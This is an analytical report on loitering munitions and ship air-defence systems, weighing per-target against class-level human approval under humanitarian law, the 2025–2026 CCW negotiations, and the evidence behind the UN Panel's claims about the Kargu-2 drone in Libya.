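# Loitering munitions, Libya and Ukraine as evidence on whether a human must approve each target

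## The question, and the older weapons that attack by target class

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades. Most shoot down missiles and aircraft that threaten a ship or a base. A few are loitering munitions, expendable armed aircraft that can wait over an area before diving on a target. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American AI-policy group ARI, lists the Phalanx gun, the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems and munitions of the Harpy type as weapons that can engage without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. States are discussing limits on such weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), using a working draft of rules called the rolling text.

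Much of the disagreement is about what a person has to approve. A commander who wants an enemy air-defence radar destroyed may approve an attack on one particular radar at a known place, or may approve "any radar of this type in this area until noon" and leave the weapon to find one. The same choice underlies the later disputes over the Kargu-2 drone in Libya and camera-guided drones in Ukraine.

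Per-target approval means that a person approves each object or person before the weapon attacks it. Class-level approval means that a person approves a target class, an area and a time, and the weapon picks the particular target. A target class is a type of object or person, such as air-defence radars or tanks, that people set a weapon to attack. A target profile is the sensor pattern, such as a radar signal or a shape in an image, that the weapon uses to recognise a member of the class. A profile can also match things outside the class. For example, anything that emits the right radar signal fits the profile, even if it is not the kind of radar the commander had in mind.

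*Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, makes the same distinction. It contrasts an operator who decides to attack a specific target, and where and when, with a weapon that applies force based on sensor inputs for some period after its user has deployed it. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put it more bluntly when presenting a joint study with the International Committee of the Red Cross, saying that the user of an autonomous weapon "does not know or choose the specific target" (quoted in SIPRI 2020).

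International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, binds the people who plan and carry out attacks under either kind of approval. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack that they expect to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require them to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that it would breach distinction or proportionality. Under per-target approval, a person can apply these rules to one object and its surroundings, whereas under class-level approval the person must apply them beforehand to every object that might fit the profile, across the whole area and period.

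### Harpy and Harop

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) began developing the Harpy in the 1980s to destroy the radars that anti-aircraft missiles depend on. IAI still markets it as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" in its brochure *HARPY* (2025). The trade publication Defense Update gives the most useful account of an attack in *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*, though it describes an older version.

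Before launch, the crew plans the mission in a ground control station and programs each munition with waypoints that mark out a patrol area. The munition carries a library of signals from hostile radars, and just before launch the crew uses a radar simulator to test the seeker, the sensor that will look for those signals. The crew may also load rules for prioritizing targets. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) describes munitions of this family that look for a preferred target and move on to a secondary one if they cannot find the first.

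A rocket then boosts the 135-kilogram aircraft out of its canister on a truck, and the aircraft flies itself to the patrol area. There the seeker searches for radar signals along and across the flight path. When it detects one, the onboard computer compares the signal with the library and ranks the threat. If the signal matches, the munition homes on it in a near-vertical dive, and the warhead explodes just above the radar to damage both the antenna and the surrounding facilities. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the munition can break off the attack and resume its patrol. If it finds no radar, it destroys itself over an area the crew designated.

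All the human decisions in this sequence come before the launch: which signals count as hostile, where to search and how long to go on. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) lists a radio-frequency seeker, and no camera, for the standard Harpy. So nobody sees the radar the munition has found, or the vehicles, houses or people next to it, and nobody chooses between two radars that both match. In the fire-and-forget version, at least, nobody can call off the attack either. IAI has also developed a data link that lets an operator designate targets remotely, so the name Harpy covers more than one arrangement.

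The Harpy's long wait in the air counters an old defence against anti-radar missiles, which home on a radar's signal. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2016) describes crews switching the radar on for perhaps a few seconds, then off again before the attacking aircraft can fix its position and fire. The American HARM, a fast missile built for the same job as the Harpy, has about 4.5 minutes between launch and detonation, according to Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*. A crew can keep its radar off for that long. It is harder to wait out a munition that stays overhead for hours and dives the next time the radar comes on, because the crew isn't defending its airspace while the radar is off.

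Loitering also explains why a commander approves a class of target rather than a particular radar. IAI advertises that a user can launch the Harpy without knowing where the target is. The commander cannot approve a particular radar before anyone has located it, and cannot approve it after launch without a link to the munition.

The Harpy's design is well documented, though mostly by its seller, IAI, and the trade press, but its use in combat is not. IAI claims "remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat" for the weapon without naming an engagement. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) considers it unclear whether any armed force has fielded such systems in an autonomous mode. In 2017 SIPRI counted only four operational loitering munitions that could find, track and attack a target alone after launch, all of them Israeli. Germany, the United Kingdom and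 the United States had each started developing something similar and given up, partly because of cost and technical problems and partly because targeting without a person was controversial.

The Harop, which IAI developed from the Harpy, adds human approval of each target. IAI's brochure *HAROP* (2025) describes a munition with day and infrared cameras, nine hours' endurance and a longer list of targets, which includes tanks, command posts, supply depots and unmanned boats as well as air defences. It flies by itself to a holding area. An operator in a control shelter then directs it to the target area, watches the video, selects a target and orders the attack, after which the munition tracks the target and dives. SIPRI found that the operator can still abort a few seconds before impact and send the munition back to loitering or have it destroy itself.

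Azerbaijan reportedly used the Harop in this way against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016. SIPRI counts six targets, including artillery, air defences and a bus full of volunteers. An Armenian defence spokesman said seven people on the bus were killed.

SIPRI also credits the Harop with a fully autonomous mode, apparently only for attacks on radars. IAI's own material mentions no radar seeker on the Harop and consistently presents it as a weapon with an operator, so the autonomous mode is best treated as reported, not confirmed. There is less doubt about the newer Mini Harpy, which IAI advertises in *MINI HARPY* (2025) as having both a radar seeker and cameras. According to Watts and Bode's catalogue, it can attack a transmitting radar without an operator, while a person guides it by camera against anything that is not transmitting. The radar seeker can also cue the camera,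 so that the operator can look at the radar and approve the strike. The same munition can work under either kind of approval, depending on how its users set it.

### Phalanx and Aegis

Ship defences adopted class-level approval for a different reason, lack of time. A missile at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre every second. If it flies five metres above the waves, the curve of the earth hides it from a radar fifteen metres above the water until it is roughly 25 kilometres away. The crew then has about 25 seconds to notice it, identify it, decide and fire, and the interceptor needs part of that time to reach it.

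The Phalanx is a 20-millimetre gun with its own radar, used against threats that get past a ship's other defences. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) states that the gun was first installed in 1980 and that it performs its own search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment. Against missiles and aircraft it fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, enough for about 20 seconds of fire.

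According to SIPRI, the gun's computer works out whether an object is getting closer, whether its present path will take it into the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun engages only objects heading for the ship at a speed between two limits, which the crew can adjust. This target profile does not distinguish a missile from an aircraft on the same path at the same speed, and few guns of this class have systems that interrogate an aircraft to learn whether it is friendly.

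Such defences have two modes of engagement. In "human-in-the-loop" mode, the operator must approve each launch, which is per-target approval. In "human-on-the-loop" mode, the crew activates the system within set parameters and it fires when it detects a threat, while the operator watches and can stop it. This is class-level approval with a veto, though the veto is less useful the fewer seconds the operator has to use it. SIPRI assumes that last-ditch guns like the Phalanx normally run in human-on-the-loop mode, but the rules navies follow are mostly not public.

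Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers, is far larger. It links a radar that can track more than 100 objects with command computers and several kinds of missile. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as an automated system that runs "from detection to kill". The first Aegis ship entered service in 1983.

Aegis operators write "doctrine statements" in advance to define automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions, according to *Fire Control Systems*, a U.S. Navy training text. A crew might, for example, tell the system to engage anything approaching from a certain direction, above a certain speed and below a certain height. Defense Media Network's *Aegis Air Defense System at Thirty* notes that this software is controlled aboard the ship, so the crew can change the conditions to suit the waters and the threat. Air-defence crews also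 load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and use them to mark the zones where it is safe to fire.

SIPRI reports that Aegis ships reserve the fully automatic setting for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. Montgomery (2019), a U.S. Navy commander, writes in *Trust in the Machine* that the standard peacetime practice is to require an operator's permission before each engagement, and that a keyed Fire Inhibit Switch can disable the missile launchers altogether. She thinks requiring permission each time is dangerous, and illustrates the danger with an invented scene in the South China Sea in which a crew with less than five seconds' warning loses its ship. In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, the analyst Paul Scharre calls the automatic setting "full auto-special" and points out that a crew has always been aboard to supervise it and turn it off.

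In the best-known disaster involving Aegis, people made the decision to fire. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to SIPRI, the system had correctly shown that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The officers, under stress and already convinced they faced an attacker, mistook it for a combat aircraft descending towards them and approved the shot.

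### Area, time and the reach of one approval

The table sets the fire-and-forget Harpy beside Aegis in its automatic mode.

| | Harpy | Aegis, automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Target class | Air-defence radars | Anti-ship cruise missiles |
| Sensor | Seeker that picks up radar signals | The ship's own radar |
| Area | A patrol area over enemy territory, up to 200 km from the launcher | The airspace around the ship |
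| Duration | 2.5 hours according to Brookings; 9 hours in Watts and Bode | As long as the crew leaves the mode on |
| Supervision | None after launch | Continuous, by the crew |
| Ability to abort | Automatic only, if the radar falls silent | The crew can stop it at any time |
| Civilians likely to be present | Depends on where the enemy puts its radars; possibly many near a town | Few on the open sea; more near shipping lanes and air routes |

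The two durations for the Harpy probably belong to different versions, since StrategyPage attributes the nine-hour figure to a later model. The last row depends more on geography than on engineering, and it can change during a mission because a mobile radar may move into a village after the munition has been launched.

A rough calculation shows how far a single approval can stretch. It is an illustration, and only the flight times and distances, which come from Brookings, are real. A HARM missile travels about 90 kilometres in 4.5 minutes; a Harpy travels about 480 in 2.5 hours. Suppose that either seeker covers a strip 10 kilometres wide and that the Harpy never crosses its own track. Suppose also that every 1,000 square kilometres holds two radars that fit the profile at the start, and that one more comes on the air there each hour. With *A* for the area in thousands of square kilometres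 and *T* for the time in hours, the number of objects that the approval could cover is

*N* = *A* × (2 + *T*)

For the HARM, *A* is 0.9 and *T* is 0.075, which gives about 2 radars. For the Harpy, *A* is 4.8 and *T* is 2.5, which gives about 22. If the munition waits nine hours and the area stays the same, the number rises to about 53. Halving the area halves the number, but halving the time reduces it by less than half, because some of the radars were there from the beginning.

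A single Harpy has one warhead and can hit at most one of the 22, but the commander would have to consider the surroundings of more places before launch to judge distinction and proportionality for whichever radar the munition finds. A Harpy battery can put up 54 munitions at once, enough to attack all 22 under one approval. The result also depends heavily on the density assumed at the start. Over a desert with a single known missile site and nothing else transmitting, *N* could stay at one for the full nine hours.

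## What each camp argues from the older weapons

Since the 1980s, navies have let the Phalanx and Aegis systems fire on approved classes of target without a human approving each one, and no treaty forbids this. Governments that accept class-level approval treat this record as settled practice. Campaigners see it as a narrow exception that has grown with little scrutiny. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts part of the precedent and wants states to put its limits in writing.

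### Approving a class, a place and a time

Supporters of class-level approval argue that if IHL required a person to decide on every object, a ship's crew would break the law each time its Phalanx fired in automatic mode, a view few governments, if any, take. They also argue that IHL regulates attacks, and that its rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions nowhere mention a separate decision on each object struck. In their view, commanders exercise judgement when they choose the class, the area and the time, even though the weapon finds its target later.

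American policy rests on similar ideas. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require them to approve each target, but a weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area they intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator.

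Israel made a similar argument in September 2026 at the CCW's group of governmental experts, according to an automatic transcript of the debate (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal*, 2026). Its delegate said that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate it, without supervising it continuously. Canada's delegate said that control could be direct or indirect and could come before or during an attack, depending on the circumstances.

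The military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher had set out the legal case in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013). They argued that even a weapon unable to tell civilians from combatants could be lawful if a commander chose to use it where there were no civilians, for example against tanks in a remote desert.

But a place can change after a weapon is activated. Norway's delegate pointed out that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges attackers to take constant care, and so to reassess when circumstances change. On this view, a judgement made before activation may be enough, but it will not always be. The objection is strongest against a weapon like the fire-and-forget Harpy, which its crew cannot recall.

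### Controlling each use of force

Opponents argue that a person must be responsible for each death because a machine cannot be held responsible. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the international coalition campaigning for a treaty, holds that accountability is only possible with "meaningful human control". Opponents also argue that the law requires reasoning about particular situations. Panama's delegate told the expert group that distinction, proportionality and precautions require a great deal of human control and reasoning. Many campaigners also object on moral grounds to automating killing, even when the machine makes no mistake.

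These premises can support a strict demand or a looser one. The philosopher Peter Asaro makes the strict demand in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012). He argues that people have a duty not to give a machine the power to initiate lethal force unless a human has determined that the force is legitimate "in each and every case". This comes close to requiring human approval of each target, at least where lives are at stake.

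Campaign organisations have taken the looser demand to Geneva. In 2013 the British group Article 36 called for meaningful human control over "individual attacks", and a single attack in the legal sense can involve several objects. Its *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) traces the legal and ethical problems to the target profile, which leaves the user not knowing the specific target or the exact time or place. It does not call for a ban on every weapon with a target profile, but it would forbid those that lack meaningful human control, including any whose operators contribute only nominal input.

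Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of Stop Killer Robots, takes much the same position. Its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) asks for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control, and accepts "context-appropriate human judgment and control" as an alternative term for such control. On 1 September 2026 its representative Bonnie Docherty urged states to adopt the draft then before them or a stronger one, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal* (2026). Norway's delegate said the draft made clear that control need not be constant and direct. An organisation that considered human approval of each target indispensable could hardly have accepted that draft, even as a minimum.

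The coalition is stricter about attacks on people. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) says the same draft contains the basis for rules on meaningful human control, but criticises states for not addressing autonomous weapons that target people, which the coalition wants banned outright. Under such a ban, a loitering munition could attack a person only if someone had chosen that person as the target. For radars and tanks, neither organisation asks in these statements for a human to approve each target. Whether a Harpy would pass their test depends on how well its crew could foresee and limit what it might hit.

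### The ICRC's line between objects and people

The ICRC's delegate told the expert group that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. In the ICRC's view, IHL does not always require direct control of the weapon itself. A crew can control the effects in advance if the target class is narrow and the area and time are limited enough. The delegate noted that the draft set no maximum area or time.

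The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) derives three rules from this. States should prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires. They should confine the rest to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. They should also ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence of people or built around a target profile that represents people.

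The restriction to objectives by nature depends on how quickly an object's legal status can change. A tank is a military objective for as long as it is a working tank. A civilian bus becomes one while it carries troops and stops being one when they get off, and a weapon that learned the shape of the bus beforehand would not register the difference. (An operator with a live picture might, though the Harop that struck a bus of volunteers in 2016 shows that a person may also decide to attack one.)

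The problem is worse when the target is a person, because a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight becomes protected at that moment, and the only sign may be a gesture. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of violating humanitarian law. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces and armed groups.

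### How far the precedent reaches

Besides their autonomy, the older weapons share conditions that limit the risk to civilians. The Harpy homes on a kind of signal that civilians seldom transmit. Phalanx and Aegis in automatic mode shoot at objects approaching a ship at high speed, with a crew watching and usually few civilians nearby. States' acceptance of these weapons shows that they do not regard per-target approval as a universal requirement, but not that they would accept class-level approval where those conditions are missing.

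A camera that recognises tanks is a fairly small step from a seeker that homes in on radars, since tanks, like radars, are military by nature. But tanks drive through towns, so a commander has to consider more of what might be around them. A camera can also be set to look for trucks as easily as tanks. A truck's shape doesn't show whose it is or what it carries, and a person's shape shows even less about whether that person may be attacked.

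American policy reflects some of these limits. Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The exemptions include operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against sudden or massed attack, provided they target objects and not people. Phalanx meets those conditions, but a new munition that hunted for infantry, or for radars over enemy territory, would not.

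Landmines offer a contrary precedent. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits mines that explode from the "presence, proximity or contact of a person" but does not prohibit mines meant for vehicles. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people uses almost the same words. Many states have therefore already accepted weapons that attack vehicles without further human action while rejecting those that attack people this way.

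Bode and Watts studied loitering munitions since the Harpy, using open sources to catalogue 24 types, which at least 16 states had acquired, and adding case studies of Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. In a summary, they report that 14 of the 24 have target profiles for people and that manufacturers advertise 18 for use in populated areas. The types meant for use against people can fly for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres.

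Bode and Watts argue that this practice lowers the standard of human control without any government announcing a new one. Each purchase of a weapon with more sensor-based targeting makes a smaller human role look normal. An operator may still have to authorise the strike but, under pressure and knowing little about the scene beyond what the munition's sensors show, may simply trust the machine's suggestion. A hard-pressed army could also switch on a munition's dormant ability to attack on its own. They want states to keep "real-time, direct human assessment" of specific targeting decisions, which is stricter than what the campaigners asked for in Geneva.

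Defenders of current practice can reply that the same weapons show that human control works. Bode and Watts acknowledge that delegates who bring up existing weapons often present them as "best practices", and the ICRC's delegate said that the limits in the 2026 draft reflected how armed forces already use autonomous weapons. The reply is consistent with Bode and Watts's study, in which most of the 24 munitions are advertised as needing an operator's authorisation. They also wrote in 2023 that armed forces did not appear to be using loitering munitions as autonomous weapons. And a munition with a target profile for people has not necessarily ever chosen a person by itself.

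The catalogue establishes that the range of targets has widened since the Harpy and that manufacturers offer more automation. Much of its information comes from those manufacturers, who have reasons to exaggerate autonomy to buyers and play it down to critics. Showing that control itself has declined would require knowing how operators made decisions in earlier wars and how they make them now, and armed forces publish very little about either.

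### When people approved the shot

In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The case is a problem for anyone who relies on human approval as a safeguard. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats and expected an air attack, and it had about seven minutes between the airliner's take-off and the launch. The U.S. Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress and an unconscious distortion of data may have played a major part in the incident.

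It also weakens the argument from accountability, because human control may be necessary for holding someone responsible but was not sufficient here. The people who made the decision were known, yet the United States disciplined no one. In 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families.

However, the case gives little support to full automation. The officers had accurate information and could have held fire, so better training or a calmer control room might have saved the airliner. An automatic mode would have avoided the error only if people had written its rules to exclude climbing aircraft on civilian frequencies.

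The Patriot air-defence system failed differently during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. According to the British board of inquiry, Patriot had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile diving on the battery, and the aircraft did not answer the electronic query that identifies friendly planes. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board found that the criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad because they covered types from around the world, not only those Iraq might have. In this report's terms, the target profile matched something outside the target class, and the person asked to approve the shot had little means of noticing the error.

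On 2 April another Patriot unit killed the pilot of an American F/A-18 after the system mistook his aircraft for a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre writes that the launchers were in automatic mode and fired when an officer ordered them made ready. A review by the US Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software.

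Supporters of class-level approval can argue from the Tornado case that a tighter profile would have helped more than a second person at the console. Bode and Watts's worry about nominal control fits the same facts. Someone who has a minute to look at a symbol the computer has already labelled "missile" can formally approve the target, but has almost nothing to judge it by. The *Vincennes* crew had better information and misread it. A rule that requires only that someone approve the target would treat the two cases alike.

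### The rolling text and the 2026 meetings

The CCW's expert group tried to turn these arguments into a definition. Its *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 18 December 2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still counts if a human operator set the parameters of the target. The Harpy therefore meets the definition, even though its crew chooses before launch which radar signals it will target.

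Elsewhere the text treats such choices as a means of control. Under it, states should make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. Setting these parameters does not stop a weapon from being autonomous, but it can help make an autonomous weapon acceptable. The text also calls for a way to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction, so a munition that nobody can recall would not be ruled out for that reason alone. The text was provisional, since the group had agreed that no part was settled until the whole was.

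The next rolling text, of 5 June 2026, still described the weapon's components as "functionally integrated". The July draft report dropped a safeguard from the December version, which would have restricted these weapons to "military objects", a term the ICRC understood as objectives by nature. The ICRC objected to the removal in its August paper. The July draft did require that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, a requirement Human Rights Watch had criticised the December text for omitting.

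At the group's last meeting, which began on 31 August, delegates discussed per-target approval almost explicitly. The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, proposed that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects of the attack that it would comply with IHL. Israel's delegate objected that readers might take this to require a human determination for each specific use, which in Israel's view IHL does not require. Pakistan's delegate had the opposite concern, that a commander could satisfy the rule by making the determination in good faith beforehand, whatever the weapon then did.

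Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate called this unworkable for air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Norway's delegate replied that nobody was asking for constant direct control, only that a person be able to apply a judgement to the weapon at the moment the law requires one. On that reading, a ship's crew could leave Aegis in automatic mode for an attack lasting seconds, but a munition that stays in the air for nine hours would be harder to justify without a data link.

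The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The international lawyer Aurel Sari explains in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the definition now covers weapons and components "operating together" that are "capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target with fatal results without the human operator taking part. Sari thinks the word "capable" broadens the definition considerably. Read literally, it would include a munition with an autonomous mode that no one has ever switched on, so the fact that a weapon meets the definition doesn't show how anyone used it.

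In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, that the report requires "control and human judgment". Earlier drafts said "human judgment and control", and Israel had welcomed the change because the earlier wording suggested continuous human control of the weapon. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others also insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version dropped predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability and the reference to ethical considerations.

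By then 76 states supported negotiating a treaty, but the CCW's Review Conference in November did not agree to negotiate one. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes a majority giving way step by step, from a binding protocol to an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the proposed text still had states "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia refused, and the states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal force open. Government experts are to report back in 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

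A state's position on the treaty does not reliably predict its view of class-level approval. Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions, but he also called human control important for complying with IHL and wanted each state to decide what form it takes. Under that position, a government could approve targets by class or require approval of each one. The ICRC asked for a binding treaty, but one under which a commander could still send a weapon to find and destroy radars that nobody had individually selected.

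## Libya in 2020: what the UN report shows

In April 2019 armed groups loyal to Khalifa Haftar, the commander who controlled eastern Libya, attacked the capital, Tripoli. The UN-recognised Government of National Accord (GNA) held the city and in November signed a military agreement with Turkey. Turkey then sent frigates, air-defence guns, howitzers, drones and advisers. On 27 March 2020 the GNA announced an offensive, and by early June its forces had pushed Haftar's away from Tripoli. The Turkish deliveries broke a UN arms embargo, as did deliveries from Russia and the United Arab Emirates to Haftar's side.

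A Panel of Experts monitored the sanctions on Libya for the UN Security Council. Its *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) runs to 548 pages, mostly about arms shipments, armed groups, fuel smuggling and frozen assets. Paragraphs 63 and 64 led news outlets around the world to report that a drone had hunted people without human control. The drone was the Kargu-2, a quadcopter made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. It carries an explosive charge and dives on its target, and is much smaller than a Harpy. In Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, Olivier Dujardin, an analyst at the French research centre CF2R, says the charge weighs under a kilogram and the drone can fly for 30 minutes, with a radio range of 5 kilometres.

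### Paragraphs 63 and 64

In paragraph 63 the Panel wrote that the GNA's side "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating Haftar fighters with unmanned combat aircraft "or" with "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and other loitering munitions. The GNA's unmanned combat aircraft were mainly Bayraktar TB2s, which people fly by remote control. Taken literally, the Panel's sentence would be true even if Bayraktars had carried out every attack. In paragraph 64 the Panel wrote that aircraft "and" autonomous weapons continually harassed the retreating units, so it evidently believed that both took part, but it did not say which targets each of them hit.

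In the next sentence of paragraph 63, which caused most of the excitement, the Panel wrote that the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". It described this as a "fire, forget and find" capability.

The Panel asserts that someone had set these drones up to attack without requiring a data link, which goes further than saying that they could. A drone that does not require a link may still have one, however, and the description fits two kinds of attack. In one, an operator marks a truck on a screen and leaves the drone to finish its dive even if the radio fails. This is per-target approval followed by terminal guidance, software that steers a weapon through the last part of its flight. In the other, the operator sends the drone towards an area to attack whatever matches a target profile, which is class-level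 approval. The word "find" suggests the second, but the Panel gave no target class, area or time limit, and did not say who had programmed the drones.

Paragraph 64 also mentions "significant casualties" among the Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems that the Emirates had supplied to Haftar. The phrase refers to lost missile systems, though several readers took it to mean dead soldiers. Some of the crews may have died with their systems, but the Panel attributed no death to a Kargu-2.

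The Panel lists its sources for the whole passage in a single footnote: confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two published analyses, social media commentary and the Panel's own analysis. The sentence about programming has no footnote of its own, but the next one, about jamming, cites a confidential source. The Panel referred readers to annex 30 for the Kargu-2, a one-page infographic on the "STM Kargu-2 loitering munition". Annexes like this document arms transfers that broke the embargo, which was the Panel's job. Whether an operator had approved each target did not affect whether Turkey had broken the embargo.

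### From presence to a death

The popular account, in which a drone hunted down and killed people on its own, is true only if the Kargu-2 was in Libya, it had an autonomous mode, someone used that mode, they used it against people, and somebody died as a result.

There is good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya. The Panel listed it among Turkey's embargo violations and gave 27 May 2020 as the date it identified the transfer. The Turkish denials quoted below concern how the drone attacks, not whether it was in Libya. The May date casts some doubt on the many accounts that place the attack in March, since the Panel dated only the start of the offensive to March and gave no date for any Kargu-2 strike.

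The evidence for an autonomous mode comes mainly from STM. The company's marketing text, reproduced in MilitaryLeak's *KARGU Autonomous Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2018), advertised onboard machine learning and an "autonomous and precise hit" against targets "(i.e. vehicle, person etc.)". The version in sUAS News' *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2020) is similar. Both say the mission can be aborted in flight, but neither explains whether the drone or the operator picks the target. Dujardin, working from STM's promotional videos, describes a drone that recognises people and vehicles but waits for its operator to select one and order the attack. The drone then dives by itself, and the link stays open so that the operator can call off the attack.

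STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, gave much the same account after the story broke. According to EurAsian Times, he told Nikkei Asia that an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel at any time before the strike. He said the drone uses autonomy only to navigate and to tell humans, animals and vehicles apart. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, acknowledged in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that Turkey could "technologically" field an autonomous attack capability, but said that people guide the drone to the target and give the final order.

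So STM and its critics agree that the drone could recognise a person. They disagree about whether it could attack one without an order, a capability that may have needed only a software change. STM's wording does not settle this, because the company later called a Kargu that homes on radio signals "fully autonomous" and then described a test in which it dived "under operator control". STM's newer products do more. Bulut Kartal (2026), in *STM’nin sürü İHA'ları Ateş Serbest-2026'ya damga vurdu*, reports an exercise in which 20 Kargus under one operator detected, classified and shared targets and then attacked with live anti-personnel warheads. The account comes from STM and leaves out whether the operator approved each target, and a demonstration in 2026 is weak evidence of what the software did in 2020.

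The only published evidence that an autonomous mode was used in Libya is the Panel's one sentence. Dujardin doubts that any witness could have supported it, because an observer could only know that a drone was flying without a link by having equipment to intercept its radio signals and knowing which frequencies to monitor. He suspects that the Panel extrapolated from STM's brochure, but that is also a guess. The Panel had confidential military sources, and someone who had prepared the drones for launch would have known their settings without intercepting anything. The Panel published nothing that would let a reader tell whether its sentence came from such a source or from the brochure.

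The Turkish denials don't settle the question either. Both men had reasons to make them, since STM hoped to export the drone and Turkey was accused of breaking the embargo. Demir also based his denial on the procedures of the Turkish armed forces, but the Panel did not specify whether Turks or Libyans had operated the Kargus.

It is even less certain that anyone used such a mode against people. The Panel mentioned convoys as well as retreating fighters, so a drone set to attack trucks would fit its description. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, says the Kargu-2 is designed as an anti-personnel weapon. That makes human targets plausible but is not evidence about any particular strike.

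There is no evidence that an autonomous Kargu-2 killed anyone. Some of Haftar's retreating forces probably died in the GNA's attacks, but the GNA was also using howitzers, rocket launchers and Bayraktar drones, any of which could have killed them. Even a body beside the wreckage of a Kargu-2 would not show how the drone had come to attack that person.

### How the story grew

The Panel's report is dated 8 March 2021, and the wider press took more than two months to notice the passage. According to The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021), *New Scientist* and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reported it first, in May. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare at the University of Maryland, wrote in the *Bulletin* article that "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it would probably be the first known case of its kind.

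News reports soon weakened or dropped that condition. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* opened by stating as fact that a drone able to choose its own targets had attacked soldiers, and added "if confirmed" in the next sentence. CNET, as excerpted in Slashdot's *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own*, quoted the Panel's sentence without the piloted aircraft and the "or", and did not mark the cut. A Business Insider headline described a "rogue killer drone" that had acted "without being instructed to", although the Panel's word was "programmed". Military Africa (2021) went furthest, reporting that a Kargu-2 had chased and killed one particular soldier as he tried to retreat, a death the Panel did not describe.

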